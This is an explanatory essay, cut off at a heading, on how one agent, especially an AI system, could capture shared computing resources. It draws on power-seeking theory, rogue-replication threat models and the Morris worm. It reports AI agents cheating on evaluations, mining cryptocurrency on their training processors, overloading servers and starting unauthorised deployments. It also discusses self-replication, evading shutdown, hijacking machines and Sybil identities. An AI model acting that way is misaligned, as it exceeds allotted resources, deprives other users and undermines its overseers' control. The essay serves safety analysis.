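# How one powerful agent could capture shared computing and network resources, and what that does to everyone else

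## Shared computing infrastructure and what it means for one user to capture it

Shared computing infrastructure consists of the machines, links, addresses and services that many independent users depend on. A hospital, a bank and a teenager watching a film may send data down the same fibre-optic cable and rent processors in the same building. Sharing saves money because nobody has to build a private internet, and it works as long as no user takes so much that the others go short. An agent captures a shared resource when it gains so large a share of it, or so much control over its rules, that everyone else can use it only on that agent's terms. An agent here is anything that acts to pursue goals, whether a person, a criminal group, a firm, a state or an AI system.

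### What users share

Charlotte Hess's *Untangling the Web* (1996) divides the physical internet into wires, routers and host computers. Data travels along the wires in packets, small units that each carry the addresses of the sender and the destination. Routers read those addresses and pass the packets on, and hosts are large machines that serve many people at once. While one user's packet occupies a stretch of wire, nobody else can use that capacity.

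Processors are shared too. A cluster is a group of computers joined to work as one, often inside a university or a company. A cloud is the commercial version, in which a firm rents out halls of processors by the hour. Both depend on the supply of chips, and a few companies own most of the chips used for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute (processing capacity) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some chips. The companies that use this compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI.

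Two other shared resources are easier to overlook: internet addresses and the common services that nearly all software relies on. Every device directly reachable on the public internet needs a numerical address, and the older address format, still in wide use, allows only about 4.3 billion. The common services include registries from which programmers download code, directories that turn names into addresses, and authorities that vouch for a website's identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, gives the example of Let's Encrypt, a free, automated identity authority that became near-universal. Such a service can take on one more website with almost no extra resources, so running out is a smaller danger than everybody's dependence on it.

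Economists call something a common-pool resource when it is hard to exclude users and one person's use leaves less for the rest. Fisheries and groundwater are the usual examples, and *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (2021), a mathematical study of resources that fail under overuse, lists radio spectrum and computing resources alongside them. Computing resources don't always fit the definition, since a cloud company can turn customers away. Hess found that exclusion on the internet is piecemeal. An operator can require an account to use a particular machine, but no rule keeps a person out of the whole network.

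### Congestion, depletion and exclusion

Congestion is demand above capacity. It arrives suddenly and shows as delay, lost data or refused requests. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) applies a standard queue model to servers. In this model, the average response time is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of jobs a server can process per second and λ is the number that arrive per second. If nine users each send 5 jobs a second to a server that can process 100, they wait about 18 milliseconds on average. If a tenth user then sends 50 jobs a second, the total of 95 is still within the server's capacity, but the average wait for everyone rises to 200 milliseconds, eleven times as long.

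Depletion occurs when total use is so high that the resource is worth less to everyone. Hess applied the word to networks so chronically congested that they almost never have enough capacity for the data people want to send. Such a network gives persistently bad service, but nothing in it is destroyed. An overloaded link recovers as soon as the load drops, whereas an overfished sea may take decades to recover, or never recover.

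Exclusion means that some users lose access because another holds the resource. It can happen on a link that is working properly, so it needs a different kind of explanation from the one in most writing on the commons.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

That writing mostly starts from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay on population growth by the biologist Garrett Hardin. He pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. So every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw two ways to prevent this, private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed that ruin was inevitable. She and her colleagues collected cases of fishers, farmers and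 forest users who had kept a shared resource going for generations under their own rules, and drew from them a set of "design principles" for lasting institutions. In laboratory games, players who could not talk to one another overused a common resource much as the theory predicts, but those who could talk face to face used far less. Hardin later narrowed his claim to "unmanaged" commons, in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

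Kishor and Niyogi apply Hardin's argument to clouds and clusters. In their model, each user divides work between fast and slow servers to cut their own waiting time, which overloads the fast servers and leaves slower ones underused. Under some traffic conditions, the loss compared with the best possible allocation has no upper limit. However, their explicit formula for the users' behaviour assumes that all users are alike.

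Models of shared resources commonly simplify by treating users as equals, which leaves out capture. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, which models a cluster whose users bid for machines, gives every user the same budget on the grounds that one user with an extremely high budget could make the outcome very inefficient or very unfair. That assumption is a sensible way to get a theorem, but it excludes capture from the model. Hardin's story excludes it too, because his herdsmen are interchangeable. In his later account, a selfish user does gain a "competitive advantage" over restrained ones, but the advantage disappears because the others soon copy him, whereas capture requires an advantage they cannot copy.

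### Four routes to capture

An agent can use more of a shared network than others can match. Huberman and Lukose (1997), in *Social Dilemmas and Internet Congestion*, observed that internet users do not pay in proportion to their use, and that consuming bandwidth greedily appears rational to each of them because each assumes that one person hardly affects the whole. That assumption is roughly right for a household but wrong for a program that opens thousands of connections at once. Congestion control holds most traffic in check by making the sending computer slow down when it detects an overloaded path. Princeton CITP's *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons* describes it as puzzling that this works at all, given that the mechanisms ignore users' incentives. But congestion control runs in the sender's own software, and a sender with the skill to rewrite that software can disable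 it.

An intruder who runs programs on ten thousand hijacked computers pays for neither the hardware nor the electricity, so cost doesn't limit the intruder as it would an honest user. In an extreme version that Reid and colleagues call "rogue replication", an AI agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, and the copies keep running after the task is over.

Buying up the supply is legal in most circumstances. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. A small laboratory may find that the next year's chips are already sold, even if nobody meant to shut it out. Some of Hardin's remedies for overuse would also allow this kind of capture. His list of ways to save overcrowded national parks included selling them off and auctioning the right to enter. Either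 would stop the overuse, but it would also let the richest bidder buy everything.

An agent that controls the rules or a chokepoint has power out of proportion to how much of the resource it uses. A chokepoint is a facility that others must pass through and cannot easily duplicate, such as the only cable to an island or the registry that records who holds which addresses. Where users set the rules by vote or by reputation, an agent can also pass itself off as many users, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. This shows that the number of accounts can be a poor measure of the number of people behind them, though it does not prove an attack, since one person may run many agents openly.

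### A shared resource with one stronger user

A small model shows what an advantage does when nobody breaks in, cheats or conspires. Four users share a resource. User i takes an amount x_i, and X is the total that all four take. Each unit is worth 12 − X to whoever holds it, so every extra unit in use lowers the worth of all the others. User i also pays a cost c_i per unit, for electricity, staff or software. Its gain is

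x_i(12 − X) − c_i x_i.

If a user takes slightly more, the extra amount brings in 12 − X − c_i per unit but lowers the value of the x_i units the user already has. The user does best to stop where the gain equals the loss, at x_i = 12 − c_i − X. When all four users have reached that point, none can gain by changing its own amount alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

With four equal users and no costs, each takes 2.4, so total use is 9.6 and the joint gain is 23.04. A sole user would take 6 and gain 36. The four could also gain 36 together by taking 1.5 each, but any one of them could then raise its own gain from 9 to about 14 by taking 3.75 while the others kept to 1.5. This is the problem Hardin described with herdsmen sharing a pasture, and here it loses the users a little over a third of what they could gain together.

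Now let one user keep its zero cost while the other three face a higher one.

| Cost per unit for the three others | Stronger user takes | Each other user takes | Total use | Stronger user gains | Each other user gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 23.04 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 17.64 | 1.44 | 21.96 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

As the gap widens, the other users are increasingly excluded and total use falls from 9.6 to 7.8 and then to 6, so the resource is less depleted. At a cost of 6, the resource is in the same condition as if four users had cooperated, and the joint gain is also the same, at 36, but one user gets all of it. An operator who looked only at the load would think the problem was solved and miss that the other three users had been shut out.

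The stronger user's advantage is enough for it to capture the resource without doing anything hostile. Like everyone else, it chooses the amount that is best for itself given what the others take, and it gains nothing from their losses as such. The other three stop because another unit would no longer leave them better off, not because they have been forced out.

Whether the load falls depends on the kind of advantage the stronger user has. Suppose again that there are no costs, and that the stronger user's only advantage is getting more out of each unit, 24 − X where the others get 12 − X. It then takes 12 units and the others again take nothing, so one user fills the resource and total use is above the 9.6 units of four equal users. Exclusion can therefore come with a light load or a heavy one, and it has to be measured separately, by who still has access and on what terms.

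The model also covers only one round. In the last row of the table, the stronger user gains more than six times what it gained among equals, and nothing in the model prevents it from using the difference to widen its advantage in the next round.

### Why an AI system is the case of most concern

Criminals, firms and states can all take these routes, and most known cases involve one of them. Each faces imperfect limits. A criminal group has only so many skilled members, a firm has to consider courts, creditors and customers, and a state's officials have little authority beyond its borders. A capable AI system that acted outside its operators' control would not face several of these limits. As software, it could run as many copies as it had machines for and hold thousands of accounts without recruiting anyone. It might combine purchases, intrusions and false identities. It could do all this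 without wanting to dominate anyone. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, including resources.

The larger difference is that more compute can make an AI system more capable, while more pasture only makes a herdsman richer. With more compute, the system can run more copies of itself, work longer on each problem or train a better successor, and any of these may help it get still more compute. Reid and colleagues treat this as the standard example of what they call "substrate capture", in which some agents gain disproportionate influence over the infrastructure they run on and that influence entrenches their advantage. They add that such dynamics also occur outside AI, but that AI agents would increase their speed and scale.

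The evidence for the loop is thin so far. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable AI agents negotiated significantly better terms with other agents. They credit Tomašev and colleagues with the extrapolation from better terms to more money, then more computing power, then still greater capability, and they state that nobody has yet observed agents capturing infrastructure at scale. Even the largest AI developers do not hold a dominant share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that this was 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Those shares belong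 to companies, whose staff decide what runs on the machines, so an AI system would have to get such a share from them or from somebody else.

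## Would a capable AI gather computing power, and how much could it get?

Whether an AI system would try to acquire a large share of the world's compute depends on its goals, and nobody knows the goals of systems that don't exist yet. Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis think this uncertainty hardly matters, because almost any goal would give such a system the same reason to collect processors. Their central idea is sound, but the argument depends on premises that its short versions leave out. An AI working without an owner's backing could probably reach only a small part of the world's compute.

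### From almost any goal to more compute

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, restates the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008): sufficiently advanced systems of any design would by default have incentives to acquire computing power and amass resources, and the side effects could be quite harmful even if the systems' goals were harmless. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't assume that a system intelligent enough to seize the world's computers wouldn't want to.

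The argument starts with an agent that has a final goal, something it values for its own sake, and picks actions by how well they serve that goal. More compute can make an AI system more capable, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to get more. If nothing in the goal weighs against getting more, and no amount is ever enough, the agent will keep acquiring compute until it reaches the machines that other people are using. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent that turned the whole planet into computers because its only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's example was an agent calculating the digits of π, which never end.

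*Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is a recent restatement of the thesis by its supporters. It compares AI agents with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel. The comparison is fair, but it only explains why an agent would want some compute, not why it would want most of it. Drivers buy a tankful of fuel and rarely try to control the supply.

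### The singleton, and what would count as a decisive share

Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can head off any threat to its own position. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. He says an agent might establish one by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to. He defines that lead by what the agent could do with it, so it does not correspond directly to a percentage of the world's chips.

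A rough yardstick is easy to build, though. Suppose that an agent gets k times as much useful work out of each chip as other users do, and that all the others combine against it. It has more effective compute than they have when its share s satisfies ks > 1 − s, or

s > 1/(1 + k).

To match all its rivals combined, an agent that uses compute no more efficiently than they do needs half of the total. If it is four times as efficient, it needs a fifth, and at nine times, a tenth. A modest share could therefore be decisive for an agent with much better software, though not for an ordinary company.

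The yardstick leaves out physical control, which favours the owners. A company can cut the power to a data centre that an intruder has taken over, however well the intruder uses the processors. No share of compute is decisive unless its holder can keep the machines running when the people who control the building want them off.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the argument the mathematical form on which most later proofs build. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The world is in one of a finite number of states. Each action moves it to another state, perhaps with some randomness, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ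 near 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy brings in more reward.

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two paths. The left path leads only to end state A, while the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. The agent stays for good in whichever end state it reaches, and it is so patient that only that state's reward matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best end state is therefore on the right with probability 3/4. With n end states on the right and one on the left, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 99.

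The result doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 9 falls on A in six of them and on B, C or D in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they write that something holds for "most" reward functions. They proved that at least half of the rearrangements favour the side with more options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the bound to three-quarters for an example with one shutdown state and three other end states. They added that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

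The main theorem compares two sets of long-run behaviour that an agent could settle into. It applies when swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and the two sets share no states with each other or with the agent's remaining worthwhile options. Under these conditions, for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The proof uses the same swap of labels to pair each reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set. Models of this sort usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

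Turner and colleagues also give a measure of power, the average ability to achieve goals from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s onwards, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for agents that barely discount future rewards. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state, which the agent cannot leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

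These proofs concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The paper acknowledges that real tasks rarely meet those conditions, but says its main conclusions should carry over. The theorem does not mention compute. In its discussion, the paper conjectures that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. It also says that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power disempowers others.

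Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to supplying the missing step. He lets an agent have any preferences over final outcomes and assumes only that it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If the more powerful position lets the agent do everything the other does, and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose it. If it also widens the range in every direction, so that the agent can improve its chances whatever it prefers, practically every agent will choose it.

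Tarsney names money, energy and compute as resources that might widen an agent's range in this way, but admits that this is heavily idealised, since extra compute would have to help with every possible end and close off no options. Compute that an agent buys openly may come close to that, but an agent that steals compute usually loses something, such as the trust of the people who gave it its work.

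### Counting outcomes is a poor guide to trained systems

Developers train a system towards a goal they want, not one chosen at random. Turner and colleagues grant that a designer's attempt to specify a good reward function is relevant information, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive for the bad kind of power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that counting the rearrangements of an agent's values that favour an action doesn't show how likely the agent is to take it. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If the values he places on the two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would multiply the rearrangements that favour crime. He would be no more likely to commit a crime, because he got his values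 from his upbringing and moral learning, not by a random draw from those rearrangements.

His second example can also be used against the fork. It replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does something like counting sheep. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is now optimal under most reward functions. In the fork, dividing A into a hundred nearly identical rooms cuts the chance that the best state lies to the right from 3/4 to 3/103, or about 3%. If that change would alter what agents do, developers could easily steer them by adding harmless states. If it would not, because any sensible agent sees that the rooms are all alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour. I find this objection hard to answer within the model.

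Training can also produce a wrong goal that isn't random. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is a small example of ordinary training leading an agent to hoard a means to its end. He answers that such systems are very simple, and that a language model understands instructions too well to make this kind of mistake. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would give every living person a tumour to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

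A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, and the evidence of how agents do act is less comforting. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in 2026 that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*). 80,000 Hours attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. A hard task and an opportunity would be enough for such an agent to use more machines than it was allotted, even if it didn't value power.

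Some researchers also look for the motive by questioning models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses a second language model to judge how a model handles invented dilemmas. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for signs of behaviour such as self-preservation or resource acquisition. These scores measure what a model writes when nothing is at stake, because it has no access to machines and does not risk being caught.

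The claim Thorstad mainly disputes is also stronger than capture requires. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that nobody has established the third claim. But an agent can shut other users out of a cluster, or out of a year's supply of chips, without coming close to disempowering humanity.

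### What it costs to get more

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people, for example, but few try to become one. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent must give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Gallow supposes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random. In a single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

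That result is consistent with the 3/4 in the fork. If the right path led to B, C or D with equal probability, and rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of the three would beat A only half the time. The right path's advantage comes entirely from letting the agent choose among the three later. Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but he denies that this amounts to a bias towards resources or survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and if it survives it faces the same choice again. Because so many possible plans begin with a round of roulette, an agent that picks a plan at random and sticks to it will probably play roulette.

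Costs weaken the bias quickly. Put a price c on the right path, with rewards still spread evenly between 0 and 1. With three end states on the right, the chance that going right is best becomes

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

| Cost of the right path | 3 end states on the right | 10 end states | 99 end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 41% | 49% |

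In the small example, the bias disappears if the agent must give up a quarter of the full range of rewards to move. Adding options makes the agent more likely to move, but if it must give up more than half the range, it will usually stay where it is, however many options there are.

Gallow warns against assuming that gathering computing power would have few drawbacks for a very capable system. A drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, and under the orthogonality thesis we can't guess what it wants. The warning holds for time and distaste, but it is less convincing for the risk of failure, which falls as the agent's skill rises, whatever it wants. Tarsney shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in every direction. Detection and shutdown therefore deter such an agent only while they remain reasonably likely.

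Many goals can also be completed. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. Most of the work that people give AI agents is more like fetching milk than calculating digits of π. But Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an agent can never be completely certain that it has finished. An agent told to make a million paperclips may keep counting them, and building better machines to count them, to remove any remaining doubt.

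The reply works only if checking is free. Suppose a job is worth 1 and each unit of compute spent on checking halves the remaining chance of error, which starts at 1. The nth unit is then worth 1/2ⁿ. If units cost the agent nothing, it always has a reason to use another. If each costs a thousandth of the job's value, the agent stops after nine. A small charge is therefore enough to limit how much compute the agent uses, but only if the agent cares about the charge, which it may not if the bill goes to the owner of a hijacked computer.

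### Why the prediction is sharpest for near-total control

Some kinds of power can't be ranked against each other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, to the second, where its chance of doing so is 92%. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is 25% rather than 11%.

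An agent with near-absolute power can bring about nearly any outcome, so it doesn't need to choose between kinds of power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such control. It predicts much less in a world of many strong actors, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. The argument is therefore weakest for the early steps an agent might take toward becoming a singleton.

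Tarsney also notes that one person's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group would accept anyone's suggestion of a pizza topping, each person has complete power over the order. But a processor busy with one agent's work is not available for another's, so the worry about other users is better justified for compute than for power in general.

### What an AI without an owner could obtain

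An AI system with no owner would need a copy of its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and machines to run them on. It would have to pay for the machines or use somebody else's without permission. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes this possibility. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR judged that the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. Even so, based on the models of 2024, it gave low priority to a separate danger threshold for replication and concentrated on testing general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

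In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used its RepliBench tests to measure the separate skills that replication needs, such as obtaining money and machines, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. It concluded that the models of the time could do many of these tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves. Success rates rose steeply in its later tests, which were also run in controlled settings.

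Scores on separate skills can overstate or understate what a system can do. A system that succeeds at each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four in only 13% of attempts, if the stages are independent. But software can try again, and twenty independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one full success. Tests of this kind also leave out the countermeasures a system would face outside the laboratory, where cloud companies close suspicious accounts, banks freeze payments and owners clean their machines.

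Whether the population grows then depends on how many new copies each copy starts, on average, before somebody removes it. If a hundred copies each start 0.9 new ones, the population dies out after about a thousand copies in all. If they each start 1.2, there are about 3,800 copies in the twentieth generation, and growth continues until machines or money run short. A modest improvement in the agents' or the defenders' skill could move the average across 1, and a success rate from a test with no defenders can't show whether a given model would be above or below it.

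METR's more recent work looks at a shorter route, in which an AI system uses machines its developer already runs. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the central finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning unauthorised runs of AI agents inside the company. An agent that did this would not need to secretly copy its weights to outside machines or rent a machine under a false name. The ROME agent was in much the same position when it used its own training processors to mine cryptocurrency.

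### The size of a rogue share

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. By then, the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips together need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent.

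The table shows what it would cost to rent different shares of the January stock, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year.

| H100 equivalents | Share of world stock | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,700 | 0.04% | 4 megawatts | $100 million |
| 150,000 | 1% | 100 megawatts | $2.6 billion |
| 1.5 million | 10% | 1 gigawatt | $26 billion |
| 7.5 million | 50% | 5 gigawatts | $131 billion |

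An AI that earned or stole $100 million a year, on the scale of a serious criminal enterprise, could rent enough computing power to run about 700 copies of its model, if each copy needed eight H100s. Each copy could work on many tasks at once, but together they would use less than a two-thousandth of the world's stock of AI computing power. A tenth of the stock would be decisive for an agent nine times as efficient as everyone else, but renting that much would take $26 billion a year and a fifth as much electricity as New York uses. The rents used here are too low for the larger shares, because demand on that scale would push prices up. Hijacking machines would avoid the rent, but their owners would see their own work slow down.

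Concentrated ownership makes the outside route even harder. The five largest owners hold 71% of the stock, which leaves a little over 4 million H100 equivalents for everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and around three-quarters of that is on chips it designed itself. An agent that took over every machine outside those five companies would hold only 29% of the world's compute, so to reach half it would also have to gain control inside at least one of them.

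An AI system inside a company is limited by the compute it can direct, which may be less or more than the company owns. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other businesses and its cloud customers, as Epoch AI points out, so a system that controlled the laboratory's chips would not control all of Google's. OpenAI owns few chips but uses 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. A system that managed OpenAI's research could come to direct much of that compute without breaking into any machines, because staff would have assigned them to it. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If they do, a system inside one of them could misuse more compute.

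## Software that took or overloaded shared machines, from 1988 to 2026

Software has already taken computing power away from people who were relying on it. In 1988, a worm did this by breaking into machines. More recently, AI agents have misused machines that their own developers had assigned to them. One agent mined cryptocurrency on the processors that were training it, and a group of agents overloaded a server inside OpenAI. There is no sign that any of these programs kept a large share of a shared resource once its owners tried to take it back.

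### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly in universities, companies and government laboratories. The worm got into computers through faults in two common network programs and by guessing passwords. It could run only on VAX and Sun-3 computers that used Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system.

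GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in 1989 that the main losses from the Morris worm were processing time on the infected computers and the hours staff spent getting them working again. The worm did not delete or alter anyone's files.

The worm used up processing time because one machine could hold many copies, each guessing passwords and attacking other machines. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives timed figures for the central computer of the University of Utah's computer science department, which the worm reached at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. The load average is the number of jobs in the queue for the processor, averaged over the last minute. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the machine divides its time equally among all the jobs.

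| Time | Load average | Share of the processor for one more job |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level at 9 p.m. | 0.5 to 2 | 33% to 67% |
| 9:21 p.m. | 5 | 17% |
| 9:41 p.m. | 7 | 13% |
| 10:01 p.m. | 16 | 6% |
| 10:41 p.m. | 27 | 4% |
| 11:21 p.m. | 37 | 3% |

At 10:06 p.m., 77 minutes after the worm arrived, the machine reached its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, who worked at Utah, killed the copies at 10:20, but new ones arrived from other machines and pushed the load to 27. He shut the computer down at 10:49. After the restart, the load reached 37 even though he was killing copies continuously.

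Some computers lost processor time to the worm even though they could not run it. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains that the worm sent its parts without first checking what kind of machine the target was, and the target used up time trying to assemble them. On one of Utah's machines, leftover files from such attempts filled 13 megabytes in five and a half hours, a noticeable amount of disk space in 1988.

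### Why its check for other copies failed

Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. Each new copy checked whether another was already running there. If so, the two compared random numbers, and the loser marked itself to quit. If this had worked every time, each machine would have ended up with a single copy, and many owners might never have noticed it.

But according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Morris feared that administrators would protect their computers by programming them to answer falsely that a copy was already there, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. Seeley, who worked from a reconstruction of the program's code, says instead that one new copy in seven skipped the check altogether. Either rule would let copies accumulate on a machine. If the rest of the mechanism Seeley describes had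 worked perfectly, 70 arrivals would have left about eleven copies, ten that skipped the check and one that survived it.

eWeek calls the ratio a fatal design flaw, but it can hardly explain what happened at Utah by itself. Filling 100 process slots with exempt copies alone would take about 700 arrivals, or one every seven seconds for 77 minutes. Each attack also started some helper processes, which would lower that number, but other faults in the program probably did much of the damage.

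One fault was that a losing copy did not stop quickly. A new copy attacked at least one other machine before it ran the check. If it then lost, it kept guessing passwords through several rounds of its main loop, each of which included two and a half minutes of waiting. New copies also had no record of which machines their parents had infected, so they kept attacking the machines they had come from.

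The check also failed when it was most needed. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several copies arrived within a few seconds, some failed to complete the exchange and were then exempt from all later checks. The exchange could also time out on a slow machine, with the same result. As more copies slowed the machine, the check failed more often and still more copies survived. A limit on use is likely to fail in this way if it depends on the overloaded machine answering promptly.

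### How people noticed the worm and stopped it

People noticed the worm because it overloaded their computers. Staff at MIT's Media Lab saw it on the first evening and mistook it for a runaway local program. When they realized what it was, they disconnected the lab from the network because the worm was taking computer time they needed for their work.

For this reason, Eichin and Rochlis think reinfection was critical to the worm's failure. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks. A worm that kept to one copy per machine would have taken much less computing power from each owner, but might have gone on taking it for far longer.

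People at universities did most of the work to stop the worm. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) records that a group at Berkeley worked out temporary measures within about twelve hours. One was to rename the compiler, the program the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. By Thursday evening, the group had posted fixes for the flaws in the network programs. According to GAO, the worm was gone from most sites by Friday evening, two days after its release. IETF's *Helminthiasis of the Internet* gives the time as 48 to 72 hours.

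Disconnecting a machine protected it from the worm but also cut off the mail that carried repair instructions. In the early hours of Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning explaining how to block some of the attacks. Administrators had shut down a mail relay on its route to keep the worm out, and the warning took almost two days to arrive. Many users lost access to the network because its operators had switched it off.

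### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

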